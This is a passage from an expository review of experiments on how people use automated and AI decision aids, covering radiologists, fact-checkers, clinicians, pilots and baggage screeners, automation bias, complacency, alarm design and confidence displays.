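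Five experienced chest specialists supplied the standard of accuracy, since most chest conditions have no definitive test. By that standard, the program was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling patients with a finding from those without. Seeing the program's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities 18% closer to the program's, but on average no closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the clinical history brought them 4% closer to that verdict, though some of the gain may reflect the specialists having read the history too.

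The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Predictions helped when the program was confident that a finding was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They hurt when the program was unsure, and when the radiologist had already been confident that the finding was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the repeat readings:

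log-odds of the final report = b × log(strength of the program's evidence) + d × log-odds of the radiologist's own opinion

The strength of the program's evidence is the probability of its prediction when the finding is present, divided by the probability of that prediction when the finding is absent. Someone who combines the evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 both to the program's evidence (b) and to their own estimate (d). The radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the program's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a finding, and the program's prediction is ten times as likely when the finding is present as when it is absent. If the two sources are independent, the correct probability is 71%, but a radiologist with these weights would report 35%.

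Under-weighting alone can't explain why predictions sometimes did harm. A radiologist who adjusts too little, but in the right direction, may fail to correct a wrong decision, but any decision that changes will improve. Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to a second error, which they call *signal dependence neglect*. Radiologists treated the program's prediction as if it were independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came from the same X-ray. This error is a general form of the correlation neglect described in the previous section.

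For example, suppose a finding occurs in 20% of patients, a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow, and the program gives a probability of 40%. The program's figure already takes the shadow into account, so if images with such a shadow usually get 60% or more, the radiologist should become less suspicious, even though 40% is above the average for all patients. In the experiment, radiologists who saw predictions between 20% and 60% raised their estimates on average, when they should have lowered them.

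Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the readings by the effect that ignoring this overlap should have. In 25.1% of readings, ignoring it would move a radiologist in the right direction and no further than the evidence justified. The predictions reduced the average error in these readings by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 22.5%, ignoring the overlap would move the radiologist in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 0.042. In the other 52.4%, the direction was right but the radiologist might overshoot, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, these effects nearly cancel, which fits the average of zero.

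The researchers conclude that radiologists and the program should mostly decide separate cases. In their calculation for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the program alone should decide about half the cases, even if a missed finding is extremely harmful. Radiologists should decide most of the others without seeing its prediction. This advice depends on how these radiologists behaved with a program they had only just started using, and 48% of them did improve with the predictions. If radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly, under the same calculation they should see the prediction in far more cases.

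### Overconfident fact-checkers

An operator may give an aid too little weight because they underrate the aid or because they overrate themselves. The dot experiments can't separate these causes, since both would lead people to stick too closely to their own answers.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes an online experiment in fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements from a database built on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of them true. The researchers calibrated probability estimates from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and showed participants the resulting probability that each statement was true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance of a larger prize.

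Participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but the two were right about different statements. When the AI gave 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better by following it.

Participants were also far too sure of themselves. Of the statements they called certainly true, 16% were false, and of those they called certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that participants responded to the AI's estimate nearly as much as they should have, but much too strongly to what they had found out or already believed. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their slight neglect of the AI.

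In the formula fitted to the radiologists, the fact-checkers' weights are about 0.8 for the AI's judgement and 1.6 for their own. Both groups gave the AI too little weight relative to their own evidence, but the radiologists did so by underrating the AI and the fact-checkers by overrating themselves. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities and distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This explanation is a guess based on two experiments that differed in task, aid and method of estimation. The distinction between the two errors still matters for design, because a label giving the aid's accuracy might help an operator who underrates the aid, while an overconfident operator may benefit more from a record of their own past mistakes.

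The two experiments also differed in how much the person and the AI relied on the same information. The fact-checkers could look things up, and their unaided judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's. They were therefore at less risk of double counting evidence than the radiologists, who looked at the same X-ray as the program. This may be why the AI's estimate improved the fact-checkers' accuracy on average, while the program's prediction did not improve the radiologists'.

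Fact-checkers put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. This did only modest damage to the evidence they found. When the AI gave a probability below 25%, participants' own evidence would have led them to the right answer about 3 percentage points less often than when they worked without the AI. At other probabilities, the loss was close to zero.

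The researchers used the first-stage results to derive a rule for dividing the work. If the AI gives a statement a probability of x, it will be right on its own with probability max(x, 1 − x). Let V(x) be the share of such statements that people get right when they can see x. Under the rule, the AI decides whenever max(x, 1 − x) is greater than V(x), which in this experiment meant when x was below 33% or above 69%. People decide the rest, with the AI's estimate on the screen. A second stage tested this rule and four alternatives on 2,000 new participants.

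| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | No AI estimate | 68.9% |
| People | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probabilities (low, middle or high) | 72.5% |
| AI | – | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | No estimate for the individual statement | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

The rule performed best, but its lead over the version that hid the estimates could easily be due to chance. Once the AI has handled the cases it is confident about, the remaining estimates are all fairly close to 50% and give people little information. When a person has to make every decision, showing the estimate is clearly worthwhile, since it raised accuracy by about 3.5 points.

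The researchers also calculated results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model with web access, which was right 86.4% of the time by itself. The best rule would still pass 13.9% of statements to people but raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw Sol's estimates and made every decision themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The calculation assumes that people would respond to a percentage from Sol exactly as they responded to the same percentage from GPT-4o in 2024.

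### Following wrong advice

The results of *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) are surprising after so much evidence of under-weighting. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, with suggestions supposedly from an AI. The researchers had set the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

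| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No one graded the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The table therefore can't show how many of these errors the radiologists would have made unaided.

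In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, once with an AI's markings and once without. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. The false markings did not reduce the count for very experienced readers, which stayed at 19, whereas the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study still got more than half of the wrongly labelled images wrong. With so few readers in each group, this difference between the studies may be due to chance.

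Advice that nothing is wrong can mislead people too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the median share of cancers that mammogram readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag the cancer. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at those cancers less.

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may be harder to doubt than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received recommendations without errors. The other half received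 recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points per case. The doctors were free to ignore the recommendations, but about 70% in both groups consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

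Every group in the trial received recommendations and took the course. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect help that the second group didn't get rather than harm from the errors, and the course may have prevented a larger loss. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

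### How the two findings fit together

The studies conflict partly because they define "automation bias" differently. Agarwal and colleagues use the term to mean giving the AI more weight than one's own evidence across all cases. In the mammogram and ChatGPT studies, it means making errors when the advice is wrong. A person can make such errors without giving the AI more weight than their own evidence overall.

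A fall in accuracy when an aid is wrong does not prove that people rely on it too much. In the dot experiments, participants working alone called about 14% of blue squares orange. Their average criterion of −0.54 when the aid wrongly reported orange implies an error rate of about 32%, assuming an unaided d′ of 2. Their error rate more than doubled even though they gave the aid too little weight. With the ideal criterion of −1.19, it would have been about 58%, but they would have made fewer errors overall. The aid is wrong on only 7 squares in 100, and the extra weight prevents more errors on the other 93 than it adds on those 7.

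Radiologists in the mammogram study made both kinds of error. The suggestions were right for 28 of the last 40 images, so a radiologist who accepted all 40 would have scored 70%. Weighting the two columns of the table in the same proportions gives scores of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. The less experienced radiologists did very badly when the suggestion was wrong, but they also gave the wrong grade to about a fifth of the images when the suggestion was right.

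How often an aid is wrong determines which error stands out. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and 9 doctors to accept or reject an AI's recommendations for 21 invented patients, 11 of which were wrong. In total, participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones (112 of 680), so over-reliance looks like the main problem.

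Suppose the same people accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice at the same rates, but from an aid that was right 93% of the time. Out of 1,000 recommendations, they would accept 35 of the 70 wrong ones and reject 153 of the 930 correct ones. Under-reliance would then cause more than four times as many errors as over-reliance. People would probably accept more advice from a better aid, but the dot experiments suggest that the increase would be too small.

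Operators most need to be able to tell good advice from bad. Counting acceptance of a correct recommendation as a hit and acceptance of a wrong one as a false alarm, participants in this study distinguished the two with a d′ of about 1. An interface that only encourages or discourages trust shifts their criterion for accepting advice, so it reduces either wrong acceptances or wrong rejections while increasing the other. To reduce both, the interface has to make wrong advice easier to recognise.

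Whether people can catch a machine's mistake depends on what they can check. A fact-checker can open a web page that contradicts the AI. A radiologist who doubts a suggested grade can only look again at the same image, and grading is partly a matter of judgement. Even people who sense that something is wrong may not act on it. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings but still accepted half of them. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists graded breast images while seeing estimates of cancer risk, some of them deliberately wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where the estimate was wrong but the trainees graded the image correctly, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate. An interface that recorded only grades would not have captured these changes.

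### The limits of planted errors

The planted errors in these studies affected 30% to 52% of the recommendations in each test. Researchers need rates this high because a session of an hour or two would otherwise contain hardly any errors to study. In the German screening programme, by contrast, a radiologist could go through thousands of "normal" tags without seeing a wrong one. No short experiment can reproduce the habits this might create, and over-reliance could be worse in practice than in the laboratory. Frequent errors may also make participants more cautious, and in one of Choudhury and colleagues' two sets of cases, trust declined during the session.

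Participants in the dot, fact-checking and nurse-and-doctor experiments learned after every decision whether they had been right, which gave them a much better chance to adjust their reliance than most operators get. They still used the aids poorly, which suggests that experience on the job won't be enough to correct under-weighting, at least where the right answer becomes known years later or never. But an operator who works with one program for years may learn which kinds of case it gets wrong, which nobody can learn from six written cases.

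Researchers also choose which cases contain the planted errors, whereas a real aid tends to fail on particular kinds of case, such as poor images or rare conditions. Some of these are difficult for people too. A specialist has a fair chance of rejecting a wrong suggestion about an image that any specialist could read, but little basis for rejecting one when the image is ambiguous to both specialist and aid. An aid may also make crude mistakes that no researcher would think of planting and any operator would notice. To find out whether hard-to-spot or obvious errors are more common, researchers have to record how operators respond to an aid's own errors, and include readings by the same operators without it. Remedies need the same kind of test, including the prompt that *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested on 72 doctors, because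 a warning that works when half the advice is wrong may go unread when almost all of it is right.

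## Experiments on how automation shifts attention and monitoring

Operators can weigh an automated aid's report against other evidence only if they look at that evidence. An aid that monitors gauges gives them a reason to look elsewhere, and an aid that marks a spot on an image draws their eyes to it. In both cases, they may not see information that contradicts the aid. Researchers usually study this shift in attention by giving people several tasks at once, because someone with nothing else to do can watch the gauges.

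### Gauges that an aid is already watching

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed high or stayed low for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

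After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. When monitoring was the only task, both groups caught the failures efficiently, so the failures were easy enough to see. People probably missed them because their attention had moved to the steering and the fuel. Making an aid less reliable every ten minutes is not a practical way to keep operators watchful, but a ten-minute trial of a new aid could end before the problem appears.

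*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, compared people with and without a monitoring aid. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave the wrong instruction for another 6. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

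Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all 6. Skitka calls missing an event an omission error and following a wrong instruction a commission error. Both are forms of automation bias.

The students made these mistakes even though they underrated the aid. Afterwards they estimated that it had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when both figures were 94%. A label stating the aid's true accuracy might therefore have made them check even less.

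The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer right on the other 12. Such an aid is worth using if all events matter equally, but not if the events it gets wrong are the dangerous ones.

A student who obeyed a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the aid instead. Skitka recorded button presses rather than eye movements, so this experiment can't show which happened. A more prominent gauge would help only in the first case, and telling people to be careful seems to help in neither. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices, simple practice does not overcome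 complacency, and training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

### False alarms and misses

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, examined whether operators' compliance with alarms is independent of their reliance on the aid's silence. In principle it should be, because each depends on a different kind of error. Frequent false alarms should make operators doubt the alarms and respond to them more slowly, but still trust the aid's silence. If the aid often misses failures, operators should keep checking the gauges while it is silent, which takes attention away from other work, but respond at once when it sounds.

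In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) used eye tracking to study 39 student pilots flying a simulated drone. The pilots flew to a series of targets, searched the camera image for small camouflaged objects along the way, and watched system gauges for failures. One group had no aid and another had a perfect auditory alarm. The other two groups had imperfect alarms. Across ten system failures, one alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three.

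| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the gauges, light workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Time from alarm to first look at the gauges, heavy workload | – | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected, heavy workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Camouflaged objects found, light workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures watched the gauges more than pilots with no aid, but when the alarm sounded they looked as quickly as those with the perfect aid. Pilots who had heard many false alarms took about four times as long to look. They then spent roughly seven seconds examining the gauges before responding, so they were checking the raw data rather than dismissing the alarm. When workload was light, every group detected every failure.

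One result doesn't fit the theory. Pilots whose aid mostly gave false alarms spent about twice as much of their time looking at the gauges as pilots with the perfect aid, even though their aid missed only one failure. The experiment was small, with about ten pilots in a group, and the difference in how many camouflaged objects the groups found could be due to chance. The published gaze shares for the four areas of the screen also add up to between 104% and 111%, so small differences between them mean little.

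Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, followed this up by exposing each person to many more automation errors. Thirty-two students steered with a joystick while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge went out of range 40 times in 80 half-minute trials. One automated aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while another gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

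Misses did not reduce compliance with alarms. Students whose aid missed failures responded to a true alarm in 0.37 seconds, about the same as with a perfect aid (0.41 seconds), while those whose aid was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds. False alarms also made students rely less on the aid's silence, since these students steered worse than students with a perfect aid even before any alarm had sounded. They were also less sensitive to failures, with a d′ of 2.04, compared with 2.61 for students whose aid missed failures and 3.03 for students with no aid.

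Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage than misses because people notice them. An operator who checks the gauge after a false alarm sees the mistake at once, whereas a miss may go unnoticed, so false alarms may lower trust in the aid as a whole. Another possibility is that students looked at the gauge in advance, which might have been reasonable because the aid prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and they could expect an alarm within seconds. Dixon and colleagues consider this too, but point out that these students then took longer to decide, although looking early should have saved time.

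Other experiments have not found the same pattern. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe), student pilots steered while an aid warned them of possible collisions with other aircraft. When the aid made four false alarms for every miss, pilots complied with it less but steered better than when it made equal numbers of each. *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018) used a simulated baggage-screening task. People reported a target faster with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms, but neither speed nor accuracy differed overall between the two aids. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) concludes that the effect may be less robust than earlier evidence suggested.

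The aids' error rates may explain part of the disagreement. The imperfect aids in Dixon and colleagues' experiment were wrong in 40% of trials, while Bartlett's was wrong in 5%. People may distrust everything an aid reports only if it is wrong very often. That could still happen in a control room, where failures are so rare that most alarms from even an accurate detector are false. The evidence doesn't support a fixed rule that false alarms are worse than misses. But the pilots in the drone experiment coped well until their workload rose, which suggests that a designer who lowers an alarm's threshold to avoid misses should test it on operators who are busy with something else.

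### How often should an operator look?

If failures are rare and other work is pressing, operators who seldom check the automation may be making the best use of their attention. In that case, it would be wrong to call them complacent, because the word implies that they should have checked more often.

Suppose each glance at the gauges costs *g* in work left undone elsewhere. Failures that the aid misses occur λ times an hour, and each costs *k* for every second it goes unnoticed. An operator who looks every *T* seconds notices such a failure after *T*/2 seconds on average, so the total cost per hour is

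3600*g*/*T* + λ*kT*/2

This is lowest when *T* = √(7200*g*/λ*k*). If the aid improves so that its misses become a hundred times rarer, the operator should look a tenth as often, and each missed failure will go unnoticed for ten times as long. If an undetected failure also becomes a hundred times as harmful, the operator should look as often as before. In Skitka's experiment, a gauge went back to normal after ten seconds in the red, and a student who hadn't responded by then had missed the event. An operator who checked at the best interval could miss many such events and appear complacent. A low detection rate, like the one Parasuraman and colleagues found with steady automation, therefore doesn't prove complacency.

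The drone pilots did roughly what they should have, according to the calculation. They looked at the gauges least when the aid was perfect and most when it often missed failures. Their flying, which was the most important task, hardly got worse with any of the aids.

It is harder to argue that Skitka's students used their attention efficiently. Watching the gauges less should have helped them elsewhere, but they did not steer measurably better than the unaided group and found the experiment just as difficult. Following wrong instructions is even harder to explain as efficient. Each instruction specified which gauge or waypoint to check and when, so checking it took a single glance, and the students believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong. However, they were taking part for course credit and may not have cared enough about a wrong answer to take that glance. The efficiency argument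 is more convincing for relying on an aid's silence, which an operator could check only by continually watching everything, than for complying with its alarms.

Designers can also make raw readings easier to check. By the same formula, an operator should look twice as often if each glance takes a quarter of the effort. Moving the readings next to the operator's main task could therefore increase checking even among operators who already divide their attention perfectly.

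### Marks that hide what they don't mark

Computer-aided detection, software that marks possible abnormalities in an image, shows readers where to look but can also stop them looking elsewhere. Researchers from Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard Medical School recorded readers' eye movements with and without it. Ridley (2012) reports in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* that readers using the software spent much more time on the marked areas and searched the rest of the image less completely. Their gains on marked targets roughly equalled their losses on unmarked ones. According to Health Imaging's *Missing the mark*, the loss was clear only when the software's main purpose was to find targets rather than to help diagnose them.

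*CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2015) describes an eye-tracking study of colon scans in which the software's marks drew readers' eyes to growths sooner, but readers spent longer on each scan.

In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a decision aid marks the wrong place. They recruited 112 professional airport security screeners and analysed the results of 99. The screeners had up to 15 seconds to inspect each of 534 X-ray images of cabin bags for bombs, guns and knives. The aid drew a red frame around possible explosives. In every group, it correctly marked 48 of the 64 bombs and made 32 mistakes. For one group, the mistakes were all false alarms on harmless bags. For a second, they were all *miscues*, frames around a harmless object in a bag that had a gun or a knife elsewhere.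 The third group saw 16 of each.

The share of knives that screeners found was about 8 percentage points lower when the aid made miscues than when it made only false alarms on harmless bags. Detection of guns, which are easier to spot, fell less, and screeners in all three groups found 90% to 93% of the bombs. Miscues from an aid for finding one kind of weapon thus made people worse at finding another. The experiment had no unaided group, so it doesn't show how many knives screeners would have found without the aid.

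Huegli and colleagues suggest that a miscue may lead screeners to stop searching. But screeners in all three groups took about the same time to find guns and knives, so perhaps the time they spent on the frame reduced the time they spent on the rest of the bag. Neither explanation fully accounts for the third group. Only a quarter of its knives were in bags with a miscue, compared with half in the second group, but its screeners were no better at finding them. Huegli and colleagues think that screeners in the second group may have learned that a frame without a bomb meant another weapon was nearby, while those in the third group could not rely on this.

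Eye-tracking could show whether screeners looked at the knives they missed. If they did, they failed to recognise them, and encouraging a wider search would not help much. Huegli and colleagues see their results as evidence against complacency, because the screeners rejected most of the wrong alarms. They argue that nobody could become complacent when only 48 of the aid's 80 alarms were correct. Real bags are a harder test for complacency, because prohibited items are much rarer than the 24% in the experiment. Airport security staff use test images to raise the rate, but it is still only about 2% to 4%.

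Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag that triggers an alarm to a second search, by hand or with equipment that detects traces of explosives, so that nobody has to decide from the screen whether the frame is right. They also recommend that the screener still inspect the whole image, since the aid misses some bombs and doesn't look for other weapons.

### Breaking a fixation

Operators can be too absorbed in another task to notice an alarm. Designers usually respond by making alarms louder or brighter, but they can also grade them so that operators can tell which ones justify an interruption. Wickens and Colcombe tested a three-level collision warning and found no overall benefit over a two-level one. In their first experiment, the three-level warning sped up responses when steering was easy and slowed them when steering was difficult.

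Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, removed something from the display rather than adding a signal. They argue that an added signal fails if operators can't detach their attention from what they are already doing. Their 23 participants, all French defence staff, sat in a closed room and used a screen to control a real ground robot outdoors, out of their sight. The robot drove itself to a search area, then handed control to the participant, who had to steer it close enough to a target to read the words on it through the robot's camera. At that moment the experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot took back control and headed for base.

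The screen showed this in three places. The battery icon turned orange with a message below it, the word for the robot's self-driving mode flashed twice, and the mission panel changed to "Back to base". Participants had practised dealing with a low battery and knew they should let the robot go. Even so, 8 of the 12 people in the control group kept trying to read the target. The robot's behaviour surprised them, and they said afterwards they hadn't noticed any of the three changes.

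For the other 11 participants, the camera picture disappeared for one second when the battery event began. An explanation of the robot's behaviour then replaced the picture for three seconds, and stayed on top of it for another three after the picture came back. The robot stood still throughout. All 11 noticed the failure, and 10 let the robot return. The eleventh knew about the battery but judged there was enough power left to carry on.

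The eye-tracker recorded the same difference. After the battery event, the control group spent 91% of the time looking at the camera picture, while the other group spent 60%. The control group looked at an average of 4.7 of the nine areas the researchers had defined, and the other group at 7.8. So the control group's problem was largely that they didn't look at the warnings, rather than that they looked but didn't understand them.

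The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to removing the picture. Unlike the control group, the second group also received a plain explanation where they were looking, and the robot stopped while they read it. A third group, with the same message placed over a picture that never disappeared, would have separated these effects. There is some evidence that removing the picture itself shifted attention, because 9 of the 11 participants looked at another part of the screen during the blank second before the message appeared, and 5 of those went straight to the battery gauge. But they may have looked elsewhere only because the centre was blank.

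Each participant flew only one mission of about four minutes, and the cue was always justified. In practice, a system would have to detect when an operator had missed something important. If it was wrong, it would blank out the picture in the middle of a delicate manoeuvre. After a few such errors, operators might start to ignore the cue, as the pilots in the drone experiment delayed their response to alarms that were often false. Dehais and colleagues recommend removing information only as a last resort, when ordinary alerts have failed and there is a serious hazard such as a collision. They also suggest using an eye-tracker to judge when to remove information and from which part of the display.

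Even a justified cue can only ensure that the operator sees the problem. In an earlier flight-simulator experiment that Dehais and colleagues cite, 2 of the 13 pilots who received a similar cue continued their landing even though they knew it was dangerous.

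## Experiments on what the display shows: certainty, evidence and reasons

How well operators use an aid's message may depend on what it contains. Besides a verdict, a display can show how certain the aid is, how accurate it usually is, why it reached the verdict, or what evidence it found. Researchers usually test these additions by showing them to only some participants.

### Alarms with more than one level

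Operators may ignore a yes-or-no alarm that is often false. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the *likelihood alarm*, which grades its warnings. In the simplest version, a yellow light means there may be a fault and a red light means there probably is one. The detector is no more sensitive than before, but a busy operator can respond to red first.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) tested this with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an aid checked containers of the finished product, 30 in 100 of which were faulty. After an alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other information about it. All three versions of the aid had a d′ of 1.7 and gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. The students practised with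 their version and then learned how often each of its signals was right.

| Alerts | Signal | How often it was right | Containers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two colours | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three colours | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made the most wrong decisions with the yes-or-no alarm and the fewest with three colours. The graded alarms reduced unnecessary repairs but did not measurably reduce the number of faulty containers students missed, which is the more dangerous error.

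The third colour helped because students wasted fewer repairs on yellow alerts, though in principle it should have made no difference. By the figures in the table, a student who repaired containers only after a red alert would make about 17 errors on the 68 alerts with either graded alarm. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that students may have treated yellow as green, which would turn the graded alarm back into a yes-or-no alarm with a stricter threshold.

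Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, compared graded alarms with the usual yes-or-no alarm and a stricter one, which sounds only on stronger evidence. Only the stricter alarm and the three-colour alarm improved how well person and alarm together told faults from normal operation, compared with the usual alarm. The stricter alarm also led to the fewest missed faults overall, even though it missed more faults itself, presumably because people obeyed it more often. Some of the benefit of grading may therefore come from changing the threshold at which the alarm sounds.

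The value of grading alerts also depends on how easily operators can check them. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey let some participants compare alerts with raw data. This improved their decisions about alerts with both the yes-or-no alarm and the likelihood alarm, but it hurt their performance on a second task only with the yes-or-no alarm. When Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) made checking harder in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, the likelihood alarm had no advantage.

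In one recent experiment, the likelihood alarm did worse than a yes-or-no alarm. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked 18 graduate students to search images of baggage for weapons, with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. With the 90% aid, students had a d′ of 1.87 when its messages were graded, well below the aid's own 2.56, but did about 11% better than the aid when its messages were yes-or-no. Each group had only six students, and the two intermediate messages appeared on only about 16% of images, so grading alone seems unlikely to have caused such a large drop. The three-level collision warning in the previous section also brought no overall benefit.

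People seem to get even less from finer grades. In the dot-sorting task, participants ignored a number showing how strong the aid's evidence was, perhaps because they did not understand the scale. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested the odds, a confidence rating, and a description in words with or without a graphic. Performance was similar with all these formats and still matched some of the least efficient models. A graded alarm may be easier to use because it helps operators choose which alerts to drop when they are short of time. The dot-sorters had the harder task of combining the grade with their own evidence.

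### What a confidence figure can tell the operator

Even a calibrated confidence figure, one that matches how often the aid is right, may not help the operator judge a particular case. If an aid is right in 80 cases out of 100 and displays "80%" every time, the figure is calibrated but does not help the operator find the 20 errors. To do that, confidence has to be higher when the aid is right than when it is wrong.

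Researchers can measure how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Uninformative scores give a result of 50%, and perfect ones give 100%. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) calculated this for two language models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, on 3,957 questions, including whether a model had lied and whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The result was 73% for Sonnet's stated confidence and 68% for Gemini's, so wrong answers often had higher confidence than right ones.

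Recalibration does not solve the problem of telling a model's errors from its correct answers. If a model is overconfident, a designer can convert every 95% to 80% and every 90% to 75%. This brings the figures closer to the model's actual accuracy but leaves the answers in the same order of confidence. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling improved calibration across the whole set of questions without necessarily making errors easier to identify.

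One study used confidence and similar signals to choose between a model's answer and that of a committee of three people, across 260 combinations of question set, signal and human-model pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the model or the committee alone, whichever was more accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a gain of only 0.4 points over the AI alone on tasks where people were right and the AI wrong in 8.9% of cases.

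### Accuracy cues and warnings

If an aid's own confidence is a poor guide to its errors, a designer can use other models to assess its answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard set of test questions and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was an average across three language models from different families.

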